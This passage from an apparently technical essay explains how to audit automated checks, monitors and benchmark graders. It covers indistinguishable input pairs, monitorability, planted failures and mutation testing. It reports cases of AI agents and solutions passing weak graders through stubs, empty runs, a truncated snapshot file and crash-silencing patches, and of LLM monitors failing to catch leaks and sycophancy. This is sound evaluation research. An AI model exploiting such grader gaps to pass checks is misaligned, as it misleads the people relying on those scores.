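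Inputs can also be compared without choosing a property. The statistician David Blackwell did this in 1953 with an ordering that Mahran relates to the partition theory. One input is at least as informative as another if someone who has the first could produce the second from it, perhaps by adding random noise, which is called garbling. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when the first input is at least as good for every possible decision. For example, the full text of a report ranks above the fact that the file exists, because anyone with the text knows that there is a file.

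Many pairs of inputs have no order in this sense. In the example with twenty solutions, neither the final answer nor the validity of the reasoning determines the other, so each is the better input for some property. TV and mutual information can rank any two inputs, but only for one property at a time. Adding a field to a check's input never lowers the limit on what the check could do, although the extra field may distract a real judge. Replacing a field can lower that limit, so it makes sense to first list what the old field was good for.

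### Properties that no single run can settle

For some properties, even a complete and accurate record of a run is not enough to decide whether the property holds. A standard example from runtime verification, the study of programs that watch a system while it operates, is "every request is eventually granted". No matter how long a monitor watches, a pending request might be granted later, and a system that has granted every request so far might ignore the next one. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) notes that every finite record could continue in a way that satisfies the property or in a way that violates it, so a monitor can never reach a verdict.

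Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) give monitors three possible verdicts. A monitor returns "true" if the property holds in every run that fits the observations, "false" if it holds in none of them, and "?" otherwise, which is exactly when an indistinguishable pair remains. Researchers call a property monitorable if a conclusive verdict is possible, but they disagree on the details. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) describes a strict definition, which requires every record to have some continuation that leads to a verdict, and a looser one, which requires only a single record that leads to a verdict. The property about requests fails both.

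A deadline makes the property easier to check. If the system must grant every request within ten minutes, a record showing a request still waiting after eleven minutes proves a violation.

Whether two cases look the same can also depend on when the check decides. Bollig describes systems in which an error is invisible when it happens. In one, a visible signal always follows two steps later, so a monitor that waits two steps can detect the error. In another, the signal always comes but may take arbitrarily long, and in a third it never comes. Bollig proves that a monitor can't guarantee detection within a given delay if and only if some faulty run and some fault-free run look identical until that delay has passed. A check that decides immediately may therefore be unable to distinguish two cases that a later check could.

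Other properties belong to a system's whole set of possible runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced that term for them, and one of its examples is a limit on the mean response time over all runs. Whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are, so its own record isn't enough to decide.

"The answer did not depend on the user's name" is also a hyperproperty. Suppose an assistant turns down Maria's loan application and says that her income is too low. An assistant that ignores names could have written this, and so could one that turned her down because of her name and gives income as the reason to everyone it rejects. The transcript is the same in both cases, so no judge can tell from it which assistant Maria was dealing with.

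A second run can reveal the difference. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same input, an auditor can submit the same application under another name, and a different decision proves that the name mattered. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines a class of hyperproperties for which a fixed number of runs is always enough to show a violation, and this one needs two runs.

Two identical decisions don't prove the opposite, because another name or a different income might still change the answer. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) deals with properties of this kind, which a finite set of observations can refute but never confirm. But an auditor can settle a narrower property, such as "this application gets the same decision under each of these 50 names", by running all 50.

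Xu tested whether language models could manage without the extra run. In this version of the customer-data experiment, the user's own value and the other customer's value came from the same pool of four, and a coin flip decided which was whose. The transcripts of leaks and of correct answers therefore had the same distribution. The table shows average balanced accuracy:

| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
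|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (it had to imagine the other run) |
| An actual second run, with the other customer's data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true value from storage (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining another run didn't help because the models had nothing to base it on. The value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value already in the transcript. When Xu let the models answer that they could not verify the case, they gave that answer in only 12.6% of cases, although it was always correct.

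Xu repeated the test with sycophancy, where a model's judgment of a claim follows the user's stated opinion. The extra run changes only that opinion, much as in the example of the user's name. Monitors with one transcript again performed at chance (49.6%). With an actual second run and a rule for comparing the two, they averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. An extra run makes the evidence available, but each model still has to be tested on each property to see whether it uses that evidence well.

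Real assistants also vary their wording from run to run, so a check that flags any difference would flag harmless rewording. Comparing only the field that matters avoids this but misses differences elsewhere in the answer. In Xu's tests, monitors told to compare only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks in a passing remark elsewhere. When told to compare everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks in remarks but also flagged 75.7% of clean answers. For the loan assistant, comparing only "approved" with "rejected" would miss a worse interest rate offered under one of the names.

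If the decision is partly random, the auditor has to compare approval rates, and the number of runs needed is proportional to the inverse square of the difference between them. Detecting a gap of one percentage point takes about a hundred times as many runs as detecting a gap of ten.

Some hyperproperties can't be checked even by observing many runs. One formal definition of confidentiality requires that for every run with secret inputs, the system could also produce a run without secret inputs that looks the same to the public. If an observer hasn't seen the matching run, the system may still produce it later. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) proves that observed runs alone can't settle many properties of this form, and proposes analyzing the system itself as well.

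### How to find pairs in practice

To find such a pair, the auditor can take a case that passed, copy out exactly what the check read, and ask what could have been different in the world without changing any of it. The list of fields from the previous audit step helps here, because a field may record a claim that may be false or an attempted action that may have failed, like the orders in MedAgentBench.

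*The Agent Knew* (2026) builds such pairs. It places an agent in two simulated worlds that have the same task, tools and random seed but differ in one fact, which decides whether an action is a violation. Until the agent sees something that reveals the fact, its context is the same in both worlds, and so are its activations, because the context and the model's weights determine them. Any monitor therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 up to that point, even if it can read the activations. A gate that has to stop the violation before then must look up the fact itself.

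The two inputs in a pair have to match, which is easy to get wrong. For an early version of the customer-data benchmark, Xu wrote one pair of values by hand for each of 40 fields. Two leading language models reviewed all 40 pairs and agreed that nobody could identify the leak from one transcript. But in 25 of the 28 pairs whose values had an order, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance by treating large values as leaks. When Xu rebuilt the pairs with random assignment, three of the paper's findings no longer held.

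An auditor should therefore compare inputs mechanically instead of asking a model whether they look alike. Exact matches are rare because most inputs contain timestamps or identifiers that differ between cases. These differences are harmless if each value is equally likely in good and bad cases, which the auditor can arrange by assigning the values at random.

The other way is to search old records for identical inputs with different labels. Xiao and Cai (2026) did this in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, as part of an audit of nine benchmarks that test whether systems can apply written rules. One of them, PolicyGuardBench, tests models used as checks. The model reads a policy and a summary of a web agent's actions, then decides whether the agent broke the policy.

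Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting labels, involving 780 of the benchmark's 59,997 records. In one pair, the policy bans access to an admin system's account pages when the risk is high, and the summary lists a click on "Reports" and an unknown action. One record is labeled "violation" and the other "no violation".

Counting these conflicts gives a limit on any deterministic model's score. Such a model gives identical inputs the same verdict, so if a group has two records labelled as violations and one labelled as compliant, it must disagree with at least one label. In the test set of the benchmark's stricter release, 60 such groups contain 143 of the 11,545 records, and any deterministic model that reads only the released input must disagree with at least 61 labels. It therefore cannot score above 99.5%, a limit that would hardly affect a comparison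 between models that score around 90%.

The summaries in a conflicting pair may have left out a detail that distinguished the two runs, in which case the input is insufficient. Or someone may have labelled one of the runs incorrectly, and the input may be fine. Xiao and Cai don't determine which explanation is right or propose new labels. An auditor with the full records could find out by checking whether the runs differ in a way that justifies both labels.

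ShARC, a benchmark about answering questions from written rules, has two records with the same question about qualifying for a benefit programme for Native American students. The expected answer is "No" in the first record, but in the second the model is supposed to ask whether the user is Native American. The expected answers differ because a field that the model doesn't see states, in the first record only, that the user is not Native American.

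Finding no conflicts is much weaker evidence. Xiao and Cai found none among ShARC's 8,276 test records, but they matched inputs exactly and would have missed the same situation in different words. Long transcripts almost never repeat, so this method probably works best for short or heavily summarised inputs. It can also miss conflicts if the people who assigned the labels read the same summary as the check. They will tend to give identical summaries the same label, so the records will look consistent even when the summary leaves out what matters.

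Two cases can get the same verdict even when the check's input shows the difference between them. Xiao and Cai give an example from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office tasks. In one task, the agent has to tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether their budgets cover it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies themselves and ran them through the official scorer. Replies with the right totals got 4 points out of 4 whether their statements about the budget were correct, missing or reversed. Changing one total from $11,917 to $11,918 reduced the score to 2. The scorer reads the chats, which include the statements about the budget, so it has the input it needs to catch the reversed ones. It misses them because its rule searches only for the totals.

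For some systems, such as communication protocols and machine controllers, a program can do the whole search. Bollig notes that, given a finite model of a system, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether any faulty run looks the same as a fault-free run for a given delay. Nobody seems to have a usable finite model of a language-model agent at work, so for agents a search can find pairs but will rarely prove that there are none.

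### Whether background knowledge counts as input

An LLM judge has a great deal of information that isn't in its prompt. One could object that this information is a second input, so the judge may still be able to distinguish two cases with the same prompt.

Outside knowledge matters for some checks. One question Xiao and Cai examined, from the legal benchmark LegalBench, asks whether a taxpayer with an income of $97,407 owes $24,056 under a section of the tax code. The text given to the model stops just before the tax rates. The full statute sets the tax at $17,544 plus 31% of income above $76,400, which comes to $24,056. A model that remembers the rates can still answer correctly, because the statute is the same for every taxpayer. Xiao and Cai would keep the question if the test allows outside knowledge, and restore the missing text if the test is meant to measure how well models apply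 the rules they are given.

However, the rates are the same whether the stated amount is right or wrong. General knowledge can help a judge interpret an input, but it is the same for both members of an indistinguishable pair. If the verdict is g(input, knowledge) and both arguments are the same in two cases, the verdict is the same too. For example, knowing that agents of a certain kind finish 60% of their reports can help a judge choose a sensible default, but the judge still can't tell which reports are unfinished from the fact that a file exists.

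A judge's knowledge affects how much of an input's information it can use. In one of Xu's control tests, every leak showed a value that the experimenter had chosen in advance from the ordinary values for that field. TV was 1, so a monitor that knew which values had been chosen could have scored 100%. The language models averaged 49.8%, because nothing they had learned about addresses or blood types indicated which values had been chosen. Xu attributes the shortfall in such a case to missing knowledge rather than poor use of the evidence.

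The objection holds for knowledge that differs between the two cases. A judge may have notes from earlier stages of the same run, or access to a database that records what happened. Mahran counts retrieval and lookups in a stored cache as part of what an agent perceives, and an auditor should likewise add them to the list of fields. If the knowledge would have been different had the bad case happened instead of the good one, it is part of the input.

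Whether a check can tell two cases apart "in principle" depends on what counts as part of the check. Mahran notes that one can draw the boundary around a bare model or around a deployed system with its tools. A judge that sees only the filename `report.md` can't tell whether the report is complete. If the same model can open the file, it is a different check with a different input, and the proof that it can't tell the cases apart no longer applies.

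The claim also depends on which cases count as possible. If an agent's software writes report.md in one step, and only after confirming that all twelve parts have text, an incomplete run can't leave a file, so the file's existence is a sufficient input. If a later version also saves drafts to report.md, the file's existence is no longer sufficient, even though the check hasn't changed.

At the other extreme, if every imaginable case counts, no input is sufficient for a claim about the future. Reynolds (2026) illustrates this in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* with Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction. The emeralds examined so far are all green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that those not yet examined are blue. Similarly, a model that answers every question on a legal benchmark correctly may be good at legal reasoning in general,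 or only at questions that come with the relevant text. The scores would be the same in both cases, and more questions of the same kind may never distinguish them.

It is therefore best to state the range of cases along with the result. For example, an engineer might write, "The file's existence is sufficient for runs of version 3, which saves only finished reports." Someone can check that claim by reading version 3's code, and the next engineer can see which change would make it false.

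## Give the check work that is known to be bad

Tracing fields and searching for indistinguishable pairs both depend on someone noticing that evidence is missing. An auditor can also run the check on planted failures, cases made bad on purpose, and count how many pass. This takes much less knowledge of how the check works and can expose faults that nobody thought to look for.

### Nothing, a stub and a near miss

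The cheapest planted failure is an empty submission. After that comes a stub, which has the right outward form but no content, and then a near miss, which is a good solution with one thing wrong. The auditor should submit good work as well, because a check that rejects everything would otherwise look perfect. Three gates for the twelve-part report would respond like this:

| Submission | Gate that looks for the file | Gate that counts headings | Gate that counts words under each heading |
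|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| An empty report.md | Passes | Rejects | Rejects |
| Twelve headings, one with blank space under it | Passes | Passes | Rejects |
| A complete report | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An auditor who tried only the first and last rows would think that all three gates worked.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, ran this kind of experiment on the official graders of several benchmarks. For tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, they built the submissions mechanically from each task's reference solution, a list of actions. They made near misses by leaving out one action or changing one value to a neighbouring one. They also added harmless steps, such as an extra lookup, to make correct solutions that differ from the reference and that the grader should accept.

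Of 146 airline and banking tasks, 89 had graders that judged every submission correctly. In 33, the grader rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near miss, and these graders caught only 53% of a task's near misses on average. The remaining 24 had a problem with the empty run. No grader rejected a correct solution for being different.

Planted failures can also be too crude to test much. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by deleting one of a grader's checks at a time and rerunning the submissions. If deleting a check changes no verdict, none of the planted failures depended on it.

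Stubs are a good test of graders that look for traces of the work. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, used to detect one type of attack by searching the database's log for the command SLEEP. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database didn't execute it, and that this inflated results by 32.5%. One grader in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam searched a statistical script for five text patterns. Zhang and colleagues matched all five with one line of code that never runs. A solution with random numbers in place of the patients' survival times also passed.

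Running the good solution first matters. In the audit of Agents' Last Exam, an AI auditor read the graders' code and reported 723 suspected faults. A second AI agent tried to refute them and could not refute 158. The researchers built and ran bad submissions for 70 of those 158, confirming 36 faults and refuting 2. One submission failed to run, and the other 31 faults stayed undecided because the reference solution didn't get full marks on the researchers' machines.

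A benchmark with many tasks already contains bad submissions, since a correct solution to one task is usually wrong for another. *Screen2Bench* (2026), a method for making computer-use tasks from screen recordings, requires each task's checks to reject simulated incorrect runs and the final state of every other task. Of 46 tasks that a baseline method produced with Claude Opus 5.5, 40 failed the full set of tests, and 32 of those had checks that accepted a wrong run.

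### An agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues tried two agents with no skill on τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. One returned nothing and scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. The agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. The other unskilled agent printed the whole database and scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

The grader compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, searches the agent's messages for required text. When a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable flight and get a refund, a good agent refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. That task has no required text, so a refusal and an empty response give the grader the same input. In a few other tasks, the required text comes straight from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database supplies it.

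These tasks still catch an agent that wrongly cancels the flight. The final database shows whether the agent made a forbidden change, but not whether it recognised that the change was forbidden and told the customer.

Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since repaired many tasks. Its *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes fixes from outside audits, especially one by Amazon, that correct wrong expected actions and tighten the evaluation criteria. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Its stated reasons for dropping the others include wrong answer keys, unclear instructions and dates in the past, but not that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

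In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that the empty run still got full marks on 23 airline tasks, nearly half of the set if it still has 50 tasks. They presumably used a version with the fixes, because their tests also covered the banking tasks that Sierra introduced with 𝜏³-Bench.

The task file sometimes already states the property that the check is missing. A sample task in EvalScope's *tau2 bench*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists no expected actions or required information, only a statement that the agent should refuse to cancel. But a language model would have to judge whether the agent refused, and Zhang and colleagues found that no task counts such statements towards its score.

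Developers who can't remove these tasks can at least publish the idle agent's score next to the others. Zhu and colleagues include this in their checklist for benchmark reports. If the idle agent scores 38%, readers can then see that an agent with 35% did worse than one that does nothing.

### Mutation testing

Software testers have a systematic way to plant failures, called mutation testing. The check under examination is a program's test suite, and the planted failures are altered copies of the program:

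1. Run the tests on the original code and confirm that they pass.
2. Make one small change to a copy of the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The altered copy is called a mutant.
3. Run the same tests on the mutant.
4. Record the mutant as killed if at least one test fails, and as surviving if they all pass.
5. Repeat with many other changes. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants.

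Many teams measure code coverage instead, which is the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. Coverage is quicker to compute, but it records only which code ran, not whether a test checked the result. For example, if a function takes 20% off a price, a test that calls it with a price of 100 and never checks the answer gives it full coverage, yet a mutant that returns 120 instead of 80 survives. Adding a check that the answer is 80 kills the mutant but leaves the coverage unchanged. The two versions of the test are an indistinguishable pair when judged by coverage, so better analysis of the coverage record can't replace mutation testing.

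Low coverage is still informative, because a test suite can't detect a fault in a line that it never runs.

*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which a language model's tests for one Java function reached 100% line and branch coverage but had a mutation score of 4%.

In another of their examples, a function checks dates, and for April it rejects any day below 1 or above 30. One mutant also rejects day 1. The model tended to test clearly invalid days, such as 0, or ordinary valid ones, such as 15. Both versions reject day 0 and accept day 15, so these tests pass on both. Only a test that expects 1 April to be valid catches the mutant. When the researchers gave the model a list of the mutants its tests had missed and asked for better tests, its new tests reached mutation scores of about 89% on two sets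 of functions.

Extreme mutation is a form of mutation testing that takes less computation and changes much more at once. It removes all the logic from a method (a function that belongs to a class) and reruns the tests, which amounts to applying the stub submission to one method at a time. A method is pseudo-tested if the tests run it but still pass after its logic is removed. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history, including a broader study of pseudo-tested methods by Vera-Pérez and colleagues. It also describes Schuler and Zeller's attempt to repair coverage itself with "checked coverage", which counts a line only if what it computes can influence something that a test examines.

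A mutant can survive even when the tests have no fault, because some changes make no difference to what the program does. Testers call these equivalent mutants, and no general procedure can identify all of them. Failures planted to check graders have the same problem. On Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, Zhang and colleagues cut short the reference solutions or corrupted their output, and the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 results. In 34 of those 44, the altered solution still met every requirement, often because the cut had removed only a printed message or another line with no effect. The other 10 were real false passes, so counting all 44 would overstate the problem by a factor of more than four.

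They had a similar experience with DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks whose graders they considered the strongest they examined. Reference solutions with one line removed still got full marks on 50 of 106 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was a comment or documentation. They therefore reported the result of removing one whole block of changes, which still got full marks on 36 tasks.

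### Tests that language models write

A high mutation score shows that tests detect changes to the code, but mutation testing assumes that the original code was correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, a study from October 2026, examines what happens when the original code is faulty. The researchers took 145 pull requests that developers had merged into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python projects, and injected faults into the code around each change. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and some other test could detect it, so none was an equivalent mutant.

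A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. The researchers ran each test on both versions and sorted the tests by the results:

| | Passes on the correct code | Fails on the correct code |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the faulty code** | Weak: can't tell the two apart | Fault-enforcing: demands the faulty behaviour |
| **Fails on the faulty code** | Fault-revealing: detects the fault | Invalid: fails either way |

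Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the rest were weak or invalid. Results would be worse in ordinary use, because test-generation tools usually keep only the tests that pass on the current code. They would discard every fault-revealing test and keep the fault-enforcing ones.

A fault-enforcing test causes problems later, when someone fixes the fault and the test fails on correct code. After several more changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of these tests still passed only on the faulty version. In a simulation of a project that collects such faults over time, the developers' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of them. The injected faults are small, artificial changes chosen because the existing tests had missed them, so these percentages don't apply to bugs in general.

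Shi and colleagues, also in October 2026, studied which kinds of fault such tests would miss. They had four language models write 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. Of these tests, 19.7% failed to compile or run successfully. The rest used an empty reference (a "null") in only 34.8% of the cases where one was relevant, a negative number in 23.8% and an empty value in 38.8%. For true-or-false inputs, the average was above 93%.

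The researchers then altered particular parts of the functions and checked whether the tests detected the changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tests scored 0.10 for catch blocks, which handle errors, and 0.31 for default branches, which handle cases that no other branch covers. An average over all the altered versions can hide these low scores, because a program may have many more ordinary lines than error-handling lines. A set of planted failures can also hide such gaps if all of them come from normal use, so it makes sense to report the pass rate for each kind of failure separately.

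### Bad work that has already passed

An auditor can search for bad work among the submissions that a check has already accepted, instead of making it. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE. An AI agent compares a passing solution with the task's instructions and writes new tests for any requirement the solution seems to miss. A new test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it. A second agent then checks, without using the reference solution, that the instructions require the behavior being tested.

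The agent also runs the official tests on the code without any solution. Some may already pass, and those tests provide no evidence that a solution works.

The procedure refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 passing solutions from leading models, which lowered the share of all 8,862 attempts counted as solving their task from 50.6% to 33.2%. Yao and colleagues audited only passes, so the corrected figure could only go down, and it still omits any good solutions that the benchmarks wrongly rejected. Deciding whether a requirement is implicit in the instructions also takes some judgment, and here a language model made that decision. But each refutation comes with a test that anyone can rerun.

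One refuted solution was for a task that required saving a program's state in compressed snapshots. An official test required one snapshot to be smaller than another, and the agent's code made it smaller by cutting off the end of the file, so no program could decompress it. The test read only the file's length, which was insufficient because a truncated file can have the same length as a valid one. Decompressing the file and comparing the contents would tell them apart.

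Benchmarks for security patches often have a similar weakness. They run the patched program on one input known to crash the original, called a proof of concept, and pass the patch if the crash is gone. *PatchBench* (2026) warns that such a patch may only suppress the crash or may break something else. It reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in one such benchmark, SEC-bench.

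Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured the difference on 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. They added the tests that each project's developers had written along with their own fix. The table shows results for three generations of Claude models:

| Model | Patch stops the crash | Patch passes the developers' tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that fail those tests |
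|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The projects' older tests hardly helped, since about 95% of Opus 4.7's patches passed them.

One of the bugs was in PHP's range() function, which crashed when given a number and an empty list. The developers corrected the faulty test of the inputs' types. Another possible patch returns an error whenever either input isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the second also rejects a number combined with the text "0", which PHP is supposed to accept. An auditor can write a bad patch like this for almost any crash-based grader by turning off the affected feature.

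A patch that fails the developers' tests may still have fixed the vulnerability, since the tests may also require one particular design. Le and colleagues call a fix that silences the crash but breaks part of the feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. This seems too strong for a patch that removes a dangerous memory error and breaks only a rare call. Still, the crash test alone can't show which kind of patch has passed. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026), a news report on the study, suggests asking vendors whether their score includes the maintainers' tests.

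### Planted failures for LLM judges

An LLM judge needs to be tested on planted failures as much as a test suite does, but these are harder to make because the judged work is often a long text with no single correct version. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) plants failures to test judges of research agents, which search for sources and write reports. A language model edited a record of an agent's work to introduce one specific failure at one place, and left the rest unchanged. Two people with graduate training then confirmed that the altered version contained the failure, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other major problem.

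This produced 472 pairs. A judge scored both versions separately and got a pair right only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. Selected results:

| Where the failure is | Pairs | Best judge | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | 140 | 45.7% | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| Its use of tools | 132 | 54.5% | 53.0% | 1.5% |
| Its final report | 200 | 47.5% | 35.0% | 39.5% |

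No judge reached 55% on any of the three. A tie counts as a miss, so these figures can't be compared directly with a coin flip. A judge that gives everything the same score gets 0%, which is presumably what happened to Qwen3-32B on reasoning. The ranking of the judges also changes with the type of failure, so a judge that does well on reports may be useless for reasoning. Newer models may do better, and someone who wants to use one as a judge can make a few dozen pairs to test it.

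This benchmark measures whether a judge scores the original above the altered version, but a gate works only if the altered version also scores below the passing mark. If the passing mark is 7 out of 10, and the judge gives the original 9 and the altered version 8, the judge has ranked the pair correctly but the gate still passes the bad version.

### How many planted failures are enough

A single planted failure that passes proves that false passes are possible. Estimating how often they happen takes more.

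Suppose an auditor submits 30 planted failures and the check rejects none of them. If the check's true rejection rate for such failures were p, the probability of no rejections would be (1 − p)³⁰. This probability drops to 5% when p is 9.5%, so with 95% confidence the true rejection rate is below about 10%. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same upper limit, a shortcut called the rule of three.

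If the check rejects all 30, then by the same calculation its false-pass rate for such failures is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

| Planted failures, all with the same verdict | The opposite verdict has a true rate below |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Thirty cases are therefore enough to show that a check misses nearly all failures of some kind, but not enough to show that it is safe to rely on. A gate that lets through 5% of bad deployments would reject all 30 planted failures about one time in five. If one of the 30 passes, the upper limit on the false-pass rate rises from 9.5% to about 15%.

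These limits assume that the cases are independent examples of the failures that matter. Thirty copies of an empty file count as one case, because a deterministic check will give them all the same verdict. If thirty cases are split evenly among six kinds of failure, there are only five of each, and rejecting all five of one kind is compatible with a false-pass rate of up to 45% for that kind.

Small categories can mislead in published results too. In *Time to REFLECT*, GPT-5.4 caught 90.9% of the structural failures in tool use, a high score next to its other results. But the percentages in that column imply that there were only 11 such pairs, of which it caught 10, so its true rate could be as low as about 64%.

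An LLM judge may give the same submission different verdicts. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which one LLM judge scores all 500 tasks. They gave it identical input twice, with its randomness setting at zero, and its verdict changed on 72 tasks. With such a judge, it's worth submitting each planted failure several times and recording how often it passes.

### What a false pass leaves open

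When a check passes a planted failure, it may have lacked the evidence or misjudged it, and a count of false passes doesn't distinguish the two. The judge in MCP-Atlas is instructed to accept numbers within 5% of the reference value. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, it accepted values that were 6% off on 40 tasks and rejected values that were 4% off on 100. The judge had both numbers and the rule, so its input was sufficient and the error was in its judgment. The file gate, by contrast, passed bad work because its input lacked the evidence. The list of fields from the code will often show which cause applies. If it doesn't, the auditor can change only what the check is shown and see whether the verdict changes.

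Good results are more informative about the input than poor ones. If a check rejects 80% of the planted failures and 10% of the good cases, the total variation distance between their inputs must be at least 0.7, apart from sampling error, because the gap between the two rejection rates cannot exceed that distance. A gap of zero is compatible with any distance.

Even then, the check may have rejected the planted failures for the wrong reason. A test suite can kill a mutant because the mutant crashes, even if no test examined its answer. Shi and colleagues gave no credit for such kills when they measured how well tests examine results. Similarly, an LLM judge might reject a planted failure because of an awkward sentence or an unusual length. *Time to REFLECT* kept its edits small and local to avoid this.

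Planted failures may not resemble natural ones. Zhang and colleagues tried an empty patch on 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks and, where they could build one, the correct patch with one line removed. On 138 of the tasks, the official tests rejected all of these patches. But they also cite an audit that found 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks had tests that accepted wrong patches.

Zhu and colleagues describe one such patch. The plotting library seaborn had to handle missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of x and y. The agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and reported an error if this left lists of different lengths. The official test deleted the same rows from both, so the lists always matched and the patch passed. This mistake comes from misunderstanding the problem, and deleting a random line from the correct solution would be very unlikely to produce it.

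How much this matters in general isn't settled. Shi and colleagues cite research by Just and colleagues that found test suites that detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults, at least under the conditions studied. They also cite a later study of tests written by language models, where the usefulness of mutation scores depended on how the evaluation was set up. A low pass rate for planted failures is probably best treated as a minimum requirement, because a check can meet it and still miss the failures that occur in practice.

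Confirmed false passes from real use make more realistic planted failures than ones an auditor invents, so it makes sense to keep them and rerun the check on them whenever the check changes. Yao and colleagues found that different agents often fail the same task in the same way. In a cheaper version of their audit, they examined a random sample of solutions in depth and reused the resulting tests on the rest. On three of the benchmarks, this found 72.4% of the refuted solutions at 15.4% of the cost. Engineers also plant faults in live systems, which makes the failures even more realistic but can affect real users.

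## Change only what the check is shown

An auditor can test whether a judge passes bad work because it lacks the evidence or because it misreads it. The auditor runs the judge twice on the same cases, adding or removing one piece of evidence between runs. The same method can show that models score well on a benchmark without the image or document that the questions are about.

### The paired experiment

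1. Collect cases with known correct verdicts.
2. Run the judge on its usual input.
3. Add one piece of evidence and run the judge again, with the same prompt and settings.
4. Compare the verdicts case by case.

If the verdicts improve with the new evidence, the usual input lacked something the judge can use. If they don't, the evidence may be irrelevant, or the judge may be unable to use it. Running a stronger judge on both inputs also helps. If it does no better than the weaker judge on the usual input, but the weaker judge improves with the new evidence, switching to a stronger judge won't fix the check.

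In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran this experiment on seven public datasets. They call a judge "informed" if it receives the material the output had to be consistent with, such as a source document, and "blind" if it doesn't.

In one of their cases, someone asked for the average cost of adding a storey to a house. The system found three passages but replied that it could not determine the cost from them. The blind judge found nothing wrong with this reply in three runs. When the same judge was shown the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gives a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply would have been correct if none of the passages had included a cost, and the blind judge could not tell the two situations apart.

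| Dataset | Task | What the blind judge lacked | Source of the correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answering and summarising from retrieved material | The retrieved material | Errors marked by annotators |
| LLM-AggreFact | Checking claims | The source document | Human labels |
| FRANK | Summarising news | The article | Human labels for each sentence |
| HaluEval | Question answering, dialogue, summarising | The supporting facts | Pairs of correct and false outputs |
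| WMT-MQM | Translation | The original sentence | Errors marked by professionals |
| IFEval | Following instructions | The instruction | A program that checks each requirement |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | The problem | An answer key |

Most of the experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. On two datasets, Kumar and colleagues compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

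The cleanest comparison uses 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, where a judge only has to say whether a document supports a claim. Without the document, the three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587, not far above chance. With it, they reached 0.775 to 0.795, and the cheapest judge was at the top of that range.

On RAGTruth, the judges had to quote the errors they found. The table gives their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine recall (the share of real errors that a judge finds) with precision (the share of its complaints that are right):

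| Judge | Answer only | Answer and source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The most expensive judge did worse without the source than the cheapest judge did with it. Opus led Gemini by only 0.02 when neither had the source and by 0.14 when both did, so on this dataset a better judge was worth paying for mainly when it had the source.

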